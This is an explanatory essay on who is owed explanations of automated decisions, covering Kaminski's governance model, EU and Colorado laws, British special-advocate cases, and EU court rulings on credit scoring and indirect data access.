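In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) finds three kinds of concern behind calls to regulate automated decisions. Dignitary concerns are about treating people as objects or mere members of a category, and secretly steering their choices. Justificatory concerns are about whether a decision rests on legitimate reasons. For example, a human can take into account that a speeding driver was on the way to hospital, while a machine might miss its relevance. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias.

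Audits, technical standards and oversight boards mostly address the instrumental concerns. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the other two. The proposal is therefore to combine individual due process rights with collaborative governance, in which regulators and companies jointly oversee whole systems.

Kaminski also thinks this collaboration will fail unless the public and other outsiders can hold it to account. The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), mostly leaves them out. An impact assessment, which sets out a system's risks, is supposed to involve the company, the regulator and third parties such as affected people or charities. According to *Binary Governance*, companies largely use the GDPR's assessments internally or discuss them only with regulators.

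Journalists and charities can also piece together individual explanations to show the public what a system is doing, though this takes a lot of time and money. Kaminski adds that people may find individual stories of discrimination more palatable than an agency's statistics.

The two uses can require different explanations. A claimant may want a short letter about her lodger, while a journalist comparing 200 letters would prefer each to list the score, the cut-off and the date of the register entry. Kaminski accepts that individual rights and systemic oversight will sometimes be in tension.

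### Who needs to understand what

Computer scientists reached a similar position by asking what makes a system understandable. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that we should not ask whether a machine-learning system is interpretable, but to whom. They describe six roles, which the housing case might fill like this:

- creators, who build or own the system: the council's data team or a contractor
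- operators, who put data in and receive the output: the officials handling claims
- executors, who make the decision: the senior officials who chose to stop payments above 80
- decision-subjects, whom the decision affects: the claimant
- data-subjects, whose personal data trained the system: past claimants
- examiners, who audit or investigate it: the auditor

One person can have several roles. In a bail case, Tomsett and colleagues count the defendant's lawyers as examiners if they scrutinise the decision on appeal. By the same reasoning, the claimant's adviser would be an examiner too. This classification makes sense for deciding what information the adviser needs, but it ignores the difference between a proxy and an overseer.

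The past claimants are easy to overlook because the council isn't deciding anything about them. But a man who received housing benefit six years ago may object to the council using his records to decide whom to suspect of fraud. An explanation of a current claimant's score would be no use to him. He would need to know what data the council used to train the system, and whether deleting his records would change it. Often the deletion would have no effect until the council retrained the system.

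*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises accounts like this for treating roles as fairly static and for conflating what people know with what they need. An auditor with no training in machine learning may want to examine single cases closely. A claimant who wins her appeal may join a tenants' group and start asking about error rates. A council that always sent claimants a short explanation and auditors a long one would serve both of these people badly.

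Needing an explanation is also different from being owed one. The data team needs to know why the score goes wrong, but if nobody tells them, the council has run its project badly but probably hasn't wronged them. Tomsett and colleagues offer their roles partly as a tool for the system's owners, who decide how much to reveal to whom, but the claimant's right to an explanation can't depend on what the owner decides.

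### A courier, a union and an inspector

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) comes closest to putting this view into law. It covers people who find work through platforms such as delivery and taxi apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The deadline matters because a directive binds governments, so workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

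Suppose a company suspends a courier's account on its app because its software flagged the account as possibly shared with a friend. By his first working day, the company should have given him a concise description of the automated systems that directly affect him, and he can ask for the full details. After the suspension, he is entitled to an explanation, a human contact to discuss it with, and written reasons. The directive also requires a human to make the decision to suspend him.

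Workers' representatives get comprehensive information about all the relevant systems, including before the company introduces or changes one. They can therefore object to a new way of detecting shared accounts before it leads to any suspensions. National authorities can get the same information on request. At least every two years, the company must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers and involve their representatives in the evaluation.

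The courier, or a representative acting for him in line with national law and practice, can ask the company to review the suspension. The company has two weeks to send a precise written reply. A union official who handles many of these reviews could compare the replies with the company's description of its system. This would be hard for a courier with only one suspension or a labour inspector with no complaints.

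### Two laws centred on the individual

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is much narrower. It entitles the affected person to an explanation from the decision-maker, but gives representatives no separate entitlement and creates no right to a review. Other articles let people complain to a market surveillance authority and bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about high-risk systems. The Act as a whole therefore has several recipients, but no equivalent of the union official who sees both the individual explanation and the company's account of the system.

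The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. The developer must tell the organisation using the system about the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. That organisation must notify people that it uses the system, and within 30 days of an adverse decision it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. People can then ask for more, including the types and sources of personal data used. They can have incorrect data corrected, but not an incorrect prediction or score.

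The claimant could use this law to find out about the register entry if it applied to her. But the law excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, so it might not require a Colorado council to tell her anything if the council described its score as a fraud control.

The Act itself doesn't clearly require the main reasons for a decision. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the state's draft rules of August 2026 would require these reasons "with specificity", as well as a description of any human reviewer's role. The law firm warns that under them employers couldn't use a tool whose vendor was unable to supply the reasons behind an individual output.

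| | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, Article 86 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Description of the systems; explanation of decisions; written reasons for serious ones such as suspension | System's role and main elements of the decision | Notice of use; description of an adverse decision and the system's role; data sources on request |
| Representative | Full details of all relevant systems | No separate entitlement | No general entitlement, though parents or guardians may receive some education notices |
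| Authority | Full details on request | Nothing under this article | No routine reports; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Who may ask for a review | The worker, or a representative acting for the worker | Nobody under this article | The affected person, where a review is "commercially reasonable" |

### Principle or bargain

A law that requires explanations for several recipients might just be a compromise. If a delivery company wants to tell nobody how its software works and a union wants the source code, they might settle on a summary for the union and a letter for each courier without agreeing about what anyone is owed.

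One way to check for a more principled basis is to imagine that every recipient but one has a full explanation, and ask whether the one left out still has a complaint. The claimant does, because she can't learn from the auditor's report what the council thinks she did. If all 10,000 claimants get excellent letters but nobody can find out who approved the cut-off, residents have a complaint too. Resolving one complaint doesn't resolve the other, so there seem to be at least two moral grounds for owing an explanation.

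The auditor has no such complaint, because an auditor checks the system on behalf of claimants and residents. Kaminski's argument shows that good regulation needs informed overseers, but not that anyone owes overseers an explanation for their own sake, so some recipients of an explanation can lack a claim of their own to it.

When the union handles the courier's review, it is using his claim. But workers may also have a claim as a group to discuss a new system before the company introduces it, when there is no individual decision to explain. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe a wider shift in privacy and AI law towards involving affected groups. If the group has its own claim, the courier can't waive the union's right to details of the system, even if he declines to hear why the app suspended him.

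Parts of Colorado's law look more like a compromise. It gives people a human review only where that is commercially reasonable, a condition that doesn't follow from any of Kaminski's three concerns. Cost can still be a principled limit, as it is for Vredenburgh, whose right to an explanation stops where the burden becomes intolerable. But someone who has lost her home needs a review just as much when the landlord's profit margins are thin.

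The view is weakest when the council can't satisfy everyone. Suppose it can show its fraud indicators to the auditor but not to the claimant. If explanations are owed on several grounds, she loses something even if the audit is excellent, but those grounds don't determine how much secrecy the public interest can justify. Colorado lets organisations withhold trade secrets as long as they tell the person that they have withheld something, but the withheld information doesn't automatically go to anyone else. The EU's highest court, in a case about credit scores, told companies to submit disputed secrets to a court or regulator.

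### When the explanations disagree

Two explanations of the same decision can differ without conflicting. The claimant's letter may mention one register entry while the auditor's file lists 40 factors. Similarly, a doctor might tell a patient that she has a broken wrist and send the surgeon a page of measurements.

But suppose another claimant scores 84, and his letter attributes the score to an undeclared adult at his address. He proves that nobody else lives there. The auditor's file shows that removing the entry lowers his score only to 82, which is still high enough for the council to stop his payment. The letter named something that had raised his score, but it misled him about what would get his money back. The letter alone didn't reveal this, and the auditor would have had to compare it with the file to find out.

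The auditor therefore needs a copy of what the council told him, and the data and system version it used that day. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an explanation generated later for an investigator should be identical to the one given at the time. Ensuring this could be very expensive if the system keeps changing as it learns. Colorado requires organisations to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. These may include the system's version identifiers, but keeping those isn't the same as keeping a working copy.

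Even honest explanations can mislead if the council chooses a different emphasis for each audience. It could tell claimants that officials make the final decision, and tell the auditor that officials rarely depart from the score because it is so reliable. Both statements might be true, but a claimant who heard the second would trust the human review much less.

### When everyone relies on someone else

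Giving explanations to more recipients can reduce the number of faulty systems they find. Suppose a union, a charity and a regulator would each spot half of all faulty systems if each thought no one else was checking. If they miss faults independently, together they would spot about 88%. But if each relaxes because the others are checking, and spots only one in five, together they would spot about 49%, slightly fewer than one careful checker working alone.

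The numbers are invented, but the worry is fairly realistic under Colorado's arrangement. Someone who gets an unhelpful notice might assume that the state is watching. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. Yet organisations don't have to report routinely to the attorney general, so the office may depend on complaints from the people who receive the notices. For the first year, the legislature gave the department $46,190, assuming that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

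Until 2030, the attorney general must offer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix seems possible and the violation is neither knowing nor repeated. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. The Chamber complains that this promise isn't binding. A job applicant who receives a vague rejection notice might object to the promise itself, since a vague notice is seldom egregious and so may not be a priority for enforcement.

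Giving each checker a definite task would help. A regulator could test a random sample of decisions every year, even if nobody has complained, and a union could publish a list of the systems it has examined, so that nobody mistakes its silence about other systems for approval.

### Connecting one case to the rest

The remaining danger is that everyone does their own job and nobody combines the results. Kaminski leaves much of this combining to charities and the press, some of which act without a mandate from the people affected. *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* argues that people should act together when using their rights to see the data held about them, but finds that enforcement of the GDPR doesn't properly support this.

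Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, suggest that the impact assessment could link individual rights to the governance of whole systems. For example, if the council's assessment recorded that the population register runs months behind, the council could add a warning to every letter based on the register and ask for proof of when a lodger left. The council would have to update the assessment as appeals came in, or the warning would cover only the problems it had foreseen.

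Information also has to pass from individual appeals to the auditor. Suppose 12 of the 600 people who lost their payments over former lodgers appeal, and all of them win. If the council records why it lost and tells the auditor, the auditor can search for other claims with the same kind of entry. But unless the council then writes to the other 588 people, they may never find out that they were entitled to the money.

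## Whether an advocate can defend someone who does not know the case

Suppose the council persuades a judge that its fraud indicators must stay secret, even from the claimant and her adviser. The judge could appoint a separate lawyer with security clearance to read the indicators and argue for her in a closed hearing. This lawyer would stand in for the claimant rather than help her argue her own case, because she would not be told the case against her.

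British courts have used lawyers in this way since 1997, mostly in cases about terrorism and national security. Ministers and officials made the decisions, and the secrets were intelligence reports, so the cases differ from disputes over automated scoring. But nearly thirty years of them give a good idea of what a lawyer can do for someone who doesn't know the government's case against them.

### Questions asked too early

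In a closed material procedure, a court can base its decision on evidence that one side never sees. The judge Chamberlain (2026) explains in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that the government's Law Officers appoint special advocates to represent the excluded person's interests, but the advocates don't take instructions from that person and aren't responsible to them. The person also has ordinary lawyers, who know only the open part of the case.

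The procedure usually goes like this:

1. The government gives the person the part of its case that it is willing to disclose.
2. The special advocate discusses this open case with the person and their ordinary lawyers.
3. The special advocate reads the secret evidence, and from then on may not communicate with them about the case without permission.
4. In closed hearings, the special advocate argues for more disclosure, questions the government's witnesses and disputes the secret evidence.
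5. The judge decides the case, often giving one judgment that the person may read and another that they may not.

The advocate therefore has to question the client before learning which questions matter. An advocate for the housing claimant might spend an hour asking her about her wages and savings, and discover the next morning that the council's whole case is about a lodger. Her ordinary lawyers can still send the advocate information in confidence, but they have to guess what would help.

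Secret evidence doesn't strictly require this ban. The human rights organisation Justice told the European Court of Human Rights about a Canadian procedure in which the lawyer could keep talking to the person after reading the secret evidence. That would help, but asking about the lodger would reveal what the council knew, and the advocate might learn nothing from vaguer questions.

Some of the first detainees refused to deal with special advocates because the Law Officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers responsible for the detention. The excluded person now nearly always chooses the advocate. That choice is still very different from the claimant asking the council to explain everything to her brother, because someone who picks a special advocate hasn't agreed to have the case kept from them.

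### An alibi needs a date

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided in February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether nine foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without charge as suspected terrorists had been given fair appeals. The court accepted that the government had good reasons for secrecy and found no sign that it had kept more secret than it needed to. It also thought special advocates could play an important role by testing the evidence. But it held in paragraph 220 that they couldn't do this "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give them effective instructions.

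The court gave the example of an allegation that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can answer this without knowing who reported him. If he was at his sister's wedding that week, he can tell his advocate, who can then use the alibi in the closed hearing. If he was near the camp for some other reason, he can explain that too. A man told only that he is involved in terrorism can do no more than deny it. The court held that a hearing is unfair if the open case consists of general assertions like this and the decision rests solely or decisively on secret evidence.

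The court then applied this test to the nine men. Five lost on this point because the government had told them about particular equipment they had bought, documents they had possessed, and meetings with named suspects, with dates and places. Two won because the government had told them only that they belonged to certain extremist groups.

The other two also won, although they knew quite a lot. The government had shown one evidence of large sums moving through his bank account, and the other evidence that he had raised money by fraud. It hadn't shown either man the evidence linking the money to terrorism. They could explain where the money came from, but the dispute was about where it went. Likewise, a council could send a claimant a list of every payment into her account without saying which one it believes is rent from a lodger.

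### Three men under control orders

Four months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the same issue in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually known as AF (No 3). Three men, AF, AN and AE, were under control orders, which could restrict a person almost as severely as house arrest. The Home Secretary needed only reasonable grounds to suspect them of involvement in terrorism.

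AF was a British and Libyan national. The open case against him was that he had links with Islamist extremists. He showed that his links with the people named were innocent. Everyone agreed that the open case didn't justify the order, so the order depended on the secret evidence. A judge had found that AF's special advocates did all they reasonably could without instructions from him, but that their efforts were ineffective. AN faced general allegations of helping to plan attacks. The government told AE, among other things, that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree", an allegation that is hard to answer except by denying it.

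The special advocates told the Lords that without instructions they can question whether a source is reliable, look for contradictions, suggest innocent interpretations and argue that the evidence is weak. They can't supply facts that only the person they represent knows. Suppose an informant reports that a man visits a block of flats every Tuesday. The advocate can ask whether the informant had a clear view of the door, but may not know that the man's aunt lives there.

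All nine judges ruled for the three men. A person under a control order must get the gist of the case, meaning enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, though not necessarily the evidence or its sources. This applies even when the judge is sure that the person could have no answer. If the Home Secretary won't disclose the gist, the court can't uphold an order that depends on it.

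The gist is therefore partly for the benefit of the advocate, who can read the evidence in AF's place but can't do much with it until AF knows what it is supposed to prove.

### Why AF had to be told

Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment, relied on the risk of error, the resentment that an unexplained sanction causes, and public confidence in the courts. These reasons support different views about who is owed an explanation.

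The risk of error fits the view that explanations should go to whoever can best find mistakes. Suspicious facts often have innocent explanations, and a judge who has heard only one side can't always tell when they do. Lord Justice Sedley had pointed out in the court below that most lawyers have seen seemingly conclusive evidence collapse after ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination.

But the risk of mistakes doesn't justify telling everyone. Lord Phillips thought some secret evidence was so strong that nothing the person said could remove a reasonable suspicion, and that experienced judges and advocates could have identified such cases without much risk of injustice. Lord Hoffmann agreed that people sometimes answer charges that seem unanswerable, but added that most lawyers know how rare this is. If mistakes were all that mattered, it might be reasonable to tell most people the gist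 of the case against them, but not the few whose cases looked hopeless.

Resentment is closer to the dignity argument, though the two aren't the same. AF's resentment gives him a claim to the gist only if he is right to resent being left out. If it is just an unpleasant side effect, the government could try to reduce it with a kinder letter. Lord Phillips called the resentment of the person and their family and friends understandable, which suggests he thought it was at least partly justified. Lord Hoffmann regarded it as a subjective feeling that even a fair procedure might not prevent.

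Lord Hoffmann mentioned an example that seventeenth-century lawyers liked to give. In Genesis, God asks Adam whether he has eaten from the tree, although God already knows. Adam's answer can't correct a mistake, so God is much like the flawless auditor who stops to ask the claimant about her lodger. Lord Hoffmann accepted that there is normally a reason to ask, but pointed out that God lost nothing by asking. When telling someone the case against them would endanger the public, he thought, a court has to consider whether withholding it would really be unfair.

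Lord Hope argued from dignity without relying on anyone's feelings. He said that everyone has the right to a fair trial, including people accused of being the most dangerous, and that courts must insist that the affected person learns what the allegation is. On this argument, AF has a claim even if he is not upset, has no family and has no chance of winning.

Disclosure for the sake of public confidence serves the community more than AF. Lord Phillips said the public needs to see that justice is done rather than take it on trust, which is close to Lazar's requirement that people can tell whether those in power are using that power legitimately. But giving AF the gist of the case in private would do little for the public, and publishing it without his name would do more. If the public trusted secret hearings completely, public confidence would be a much weaker reason for disclosure, but AF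 would be no better able to defend himself.

### Nine votes and some doubts

According to the UKSC Blog, the judges were unanimous on the result but agreed much less on whether it was right. Lord Hoffmann thought the European Court's decision was wrong and might have destroyed the control order system. He followed it only because a treaty obliged Britain to. Lord Rodger said the Lords had no real choice. Lord Carswell said not everyone would prefer the European Court's approach, and Lord Brown thought there was room for at least two views. He worried that it is sometimes impossible to describe an allegation without revealing its source. For example, if only two people were in the room when a man bought a detonator, telling him the date also reveals who informed on him.

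Lord Hope and Lord Scott, by contrast, agreed with the European Court in principle. Lord Scott thought English law would have led to the same result without it.

The unanimous vote is therefore only modest evidence that the person is morally entitled to the gist. Baroness Hale's change of mind may be better evidence. In 2007 she was in a majority that thought a special advocate could sometimes make a hearing fair even if the person learned very little. By 2009 she thought she had been "far too sanguine". Special advocates had since explained that, when courts decided what to disclose, judges upheld the vast majority of the government's objections, and that evidence could stay secret even if it might clear the person.

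The gist requirement also doesn't protect everyone who has a special advocate. Lord Phillips applied it to people facing consequences as severe as a control order. The Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* describes a 2026 case in which police had seized the work phone of a solicitor, Fahad Ansari. The judge had to choose between the gist requirement and a lower standard, under which the police needed to disclose only what wouldn't damage national security. According to the Law Gazette, Ansari's special advocate argued that the police should disclose some of the secret material, which the police opposed.

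### Better-resourced advocates

In 2013 Parliament allowed closed procedures in ordinary civil cases, such as claims for damages against the intelligence services, and required a review after five years. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, carried out the review and reported his findings in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He was asked to examine how the procedure worked, not whether it should exist.

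Ouseley concluded that the procedure was broadly doing what Parliament intended. Without it, courts would have had to exclude the secret evidence altogether, and either side could have lost because its best evidence was missing. Campaign Against Arms Trade won its case in the Court of Appeal, and Ouseley thought it clearly won because of secret evidence. That was a success for the procedure, but unlike AF, the campaign was challenging the government's conduct and nobody had accused it of anything, so it had no alibi to offer. An advocate who can see how officials reached a decision may be able to show, without the client's help, that they reached it badly.

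Ouseley was much more critical of the support that special advocates received. They needed more training and staff, and a way to look up earlier secret judgments. The shortages were worst in Northern Ireland. He also found that many claims for damages settled after the advocates and the government had worked out what the secret evidence was, but before the claimant learned any more of it. The claimant then had to decide whether to accept an offer without knowing how strong the case was. Ouseley recommended that advocates be able to attend settlement talks, and that the government consider letting them give general advice on an offer.

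Special advocates had been making some of these complaints for years. In the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021), one of them introduced 33 advocates' joint submission to Ouseley's review. In April 2024, 25 advocates, most of those then practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they couldn't in good conscience accept new appointments until the government dealt with the defects. The blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) distinguishes the system's structural unfairness from the extra unfairness that poor support adds, and mentions that the advocates' pay rates hadn't changed since 2001.

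The government replied the next month and, according to the Law Gazette, said it would take forward 16 of Ouseley's 20 recommendations. It promised a searchable database of summaries of secret judgments and said it would find out what further training would require. Angus McCullough, an experienced special advocate, called the reply "profoundly disappointing" and complained that it was non-committal about timing and concrete steps.

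In its reply, *Closed Material Procedure* (2024), the Ministry of Justice rejected the idea of advocates attending settlement talks. It argued that these talks are generally about open matters, and that including people who had read the secret material would put national security at risk. It agreed that the court rules should let an advocate communicate with the excluded person without going to a judge if the government consents. This saves time, but the government still checks every message.

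Even if the government gave the special advocates everything they asked for, including more time to prepare and access to how judges had decided similar points before, they still wouldn't know about the aunt on the third floor. Money and training can fix the poor support, but the advocate lacks this knowledge because of the role itself, and the usual remedy is to tell the affected person more.

Poor support is still worse for special advocates than for ordinary lawyers. A claimant may notice and complain if her own lawyer misses an obvious point, but a special advocate's client can't notice the mistake because the client isn't allowed in the room.

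### The safe

Special advocates rely on the government for secure computers and for a support office that delivers and collects secret papers. The office is part of the Government Legal Department, whose other lawyers represent the advocates' opponents. It is supposed to act independently, but in January 2026 it failed to do so.

According to Chamberlain, Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, is suing over claims that British intelligence agencies supplied questions for his interrogation while the CIA was torturing him. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, still had papers from a similar case that had settled, though she had twice asked the support office to take some of them back. She used the papers to argue successfully that the government should search more widely for evidence in al-Libi's case. Nobody objected at the hearings, but the Secret Intelligence Service pressed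 for the papers' return.

At 2.08pm on 20 January a security officer emailed Toney to say that officials would collect the papers that day. She replied at 2.31pm that she was away, that she didn't agree to the removal of her notes, and that the officials should come later in the week. The officer had already left and didn't see her reply. That afternoon her chambers' staff let in three people, including a member of the legal team representing the government against al-Libi. They went through her safe, took files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

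Chamberlain found that the entry was lawful and that the intelligence officers hadn't acted for an improper purpose. But he criticised the conduct of the officials involved in five respects:

- Some of them had suspected Toney of impropriety, and even discussed reporting her, without any basis.
- Security staff spoke as though advocates' notes belonged to the government.
- The support office should have resisted the hurried collection.
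- Officials gave too little thought to material that had to stay confidential from the government.
- They ignored the fact that the safe also held papers from her other work.

The government apologised and returned the papers after a hearing in February. In June, Chamberlain left open whether the court should do anything more and waited for new rules on collecting papers.

These problems aren't an unavoidable part of the role, though a larger budget wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. Secret papers need secure storage, and someone may have to collect them, but that person needn't be a colleague of the opposing lawyers. Chamberlain thought that, at a minimum, only staff working for the support office should collect them.

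He also ruled that special advocates need permission from the court or from whoever supplied a secret document before using it in another case. He would have given Toney permission if she had asked. Still, the rule makes it harder for a special advocate to notice a pattern in one person's case and use it to help the next person, as Vredenburgh hopes free experts will do.

### From terrorism to housing benefit

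The gist requirement carries over easily to the claimant's case. "We think another adult with an undeclared income lives with you" gives her the gist, because she can reply that the lodger left in March. "Your claim has features associated with fraud" gives her as little to answer as the allegation of a jihadi pedigree gave AE.

Some automated decisions may have no gist of this kind. Suppose a man's score of 86 comes from forty weak signals, such as a new phone number and an address in a certain postcode. The council has found only that he resembles people who have cheated. It doesn't allege that he did anything on a particular date, so he can't answer with an alibi. He can object that resemblance is a bad reason to stop anyone's rent money, but only if he knows that it is the reason.

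His advocate, however, might be better placed than AF's was. With access to the system, the advocate could change his postcode and see whether the score changes, or find out how often people with similar scores turn out to be honest. An informant can't be tested in these ways. A substitute could therefore be quite good at showing that a scoring rule is unreliable but still very poor at showing that the facts about one person are wrong.

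The case for secrecy is also usually much weaker for automated decisions. Revealing an intelligence source may get someone killed, whereas revealing a fraud indicator may help some people keep money they aren't entitled to. AF (No 3) sets a minimum level of disclosure for when the government has very good reasons to say nothing. A council with a weaker reason should find it harder to justify disclosing only the gist.

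The two cases also differ in scale. By June 2009 the government had put 38 people under control orders, while the council stopped 10,000 payments. An advocate who spent one day on each stopped payment and worked 220 days a year would need about 45 years. The same scoring rule applies in every case, so the council could save most of that time by having one advocate examine it on behalf of everyone. But someone would still have to ask each claimant who else lives in her home.

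## Whether a court or regulator can check a decision on the person's behalf

A special advocate argues for the excluded person. Regulators and courts don't take her side, but they can often demand documents that she and her lawyer can't get. Suppose the council in the housing case won't show the claimant its scoring rule because the contractor who wrote it regards it as a trade secret. A data protection regulator could read the rule and tell her whether the council had treated her lawfully. Cases from Austria, Belgium and Texas give some idea of how much such a check would help her.

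### A €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known in court as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found she wasn't creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection regulator, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK little more than that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

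CK asked the city council of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The council refused because it thought the agency had explained enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since losing. She challenged this refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
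- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

With these, CK or someone helping her could redo the calculation. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If someone with the same data had received a different score, the agency's explanation would probably be false.

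The agency gave CK a score showing very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that a right to information would be useless if companies could give people incorrect information. It asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

### Why a formula isn't enough

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The main purpose of this right is to let them give their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for it.

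CK therefore has to be able to understand the explanation. A company can't satisfy the GDPR by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. If the Vienna court confirmed that the good score the agency disclosed differed from the bad one, the agency would also have to explain why.

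But CK could understand the sentence about her address without knowing whether it was true. Someone could use the explanation the court described to argue with the decision, and the expert's list to check the calculation. The court didn't say that everyone must get what the expert asked for, but it did say that the explanation must describe the procedure the company "actually applied", and that CK has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct.

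### Opening the parcel

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. Because regulators and courts must decide this case by case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria couldn't keep its general rule denying access that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice also repeated that protecting secrets shouldn't leave the person with no information.

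On this reading, the regulator examines the explanation and decides how much of it CK receives. The regulator may have to withhold part of it, but the explanation is still owed to CK, and she receives the rest.

The Vienna court had asked whether a regulator or court should also verify that the company's information was accurate, but the EU court's answer mentions only weighing the competing interests. Regulators can investigate accuracy, but if a regulator agrees to keep the formula from CK and never runs it on her data, nobody has checked the part she can't see.

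### Regulators who were satisfied too easily

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), said in a circular that the judgment set a high standard and that a general description of credit scoring would not be enough. A German regulator had been much easier to satisfy. According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a woman applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and the credit agency SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96% for her. The bank treated this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment and she had kept up a mortgage.

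SCHUFA sent her general information about its scoring, and in 2020 the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse decided that this was enough. She sued the commissioner. In late 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden applied the CK judgment and ruled in her favour. SCHUFA may keep its formula secret, but it must tell her which of her data it used, rank them by their effect on her score, and explain why they help to predict whether she will repay. The commissioner must act but may choose how to enforce this, according to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce.

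If SCHUFA had given its explanation only to the commissioner, the matter would have ended in 2020. It continued because the woman could see that a bad score made little sense for someone with her history, and because she had her own right to go to court.

Other courts have limited who can use the CK judgment. An Austrian man wanted to know the logic behind a score that a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court ruled for him because the company's system could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or instalments on the basis of such scores. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturned the ruling because the lower court hadn't established that anyone had actually made such a decision about him.

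Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar question in October 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that the right to details of the calculation depends on whether a company relied decisively on the score. The court sent four cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now, though Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, adds that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof. That could matter a lot, since a customer usually doesn't know how much weight a shop gave her score. If she has to prove this before getting an explanation, she already needs some of the information she is asking for.

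### "The necessary verifications"

In Belgium, a man known as BA couldn't ask for his data directly. In 2016 BA, who worked part-time for a charity, wanted to help set up and dismantle the installations for an event in Brussels. The National Security Authority refused him clearance because, according to its information, he had taken part in ten demonstrations since 2007.

In 2020 his lawyer asked the regulator that oversees police data to get him access to his records. The regulator replied that he had only an indirect right of access, so it would check the records for him. Four months later it emailed to say that it had carried out the necessary verifications. It added, "If necessary, the personal data have been amended or erased." It said Belgian law didn't allow it to tell him anything else.

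This is like getting your car back from a garage with a note saying that the mechanic did all the necessary checks and any necessary repairs. BA couldn't tell whether the police records about him were accurate, whether the regulator had corrected anything, or whether he should apply for clearance again.

He also had nobody to sue. Belgian law allowed an action against the police, who held the data, but the regulator was exercising his rights against them on his behalf. The law provided no such action against the regulator. The first court he went to decided it had no jurisdiction.

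The EU court ruled on BA's case in *Ligue des droits humains v Organe de contrôle de l'information policière* (2023). It held that a regulator makes a legally binding decision when it tells someone that it has finished checking, so the person must be able to challenge that decision in court. EU law allows the short reply that BA received, but countries can't limit regulators to that reply in every case. If secrecy doesn't prevent it, the person should learn enough to defend their rights and decide whether to go to court. As far as possible, national law should also leave the regulator some discretion to decide whether it can tell the person the result in brief and what it has corrected.

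### Checking the checker

If the regulator can tell the person only the minimum, the judge must be able to see more. The resulting procedure works like this:

1. The police refuse access to the records and write down their reasons.
2. The regulator examines the records, orders any corrections and discusses with the police, in confidence, what it may tell the person.
3. The regulator tells the person at least that it has finished, and that he can go to court.
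4. If he does, the judge examines the regulator's grounds and evidence, the conclusions it drew and the reasons for keeping him uninformed.

This makes it harder for a regulator to glance at a file and send a standard email. But the judge sees the file only if BA sues, and BA must decide whether to pay for a lawyer without knowing whether anything is wrong. Most people who get the standard email will probably give up, including some whose records are wrong.

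The judge may also repeat the regulator's mistakes. If a police officer confused BA with another man at a demonstration in 2011, the regulator and the judge will both read the same false entry. The EU court partly recognised this problem by requiring procedures that respect both the person's right to be heard and the need for secrecy. This resembles the British requirement to disclose the gist of a case.

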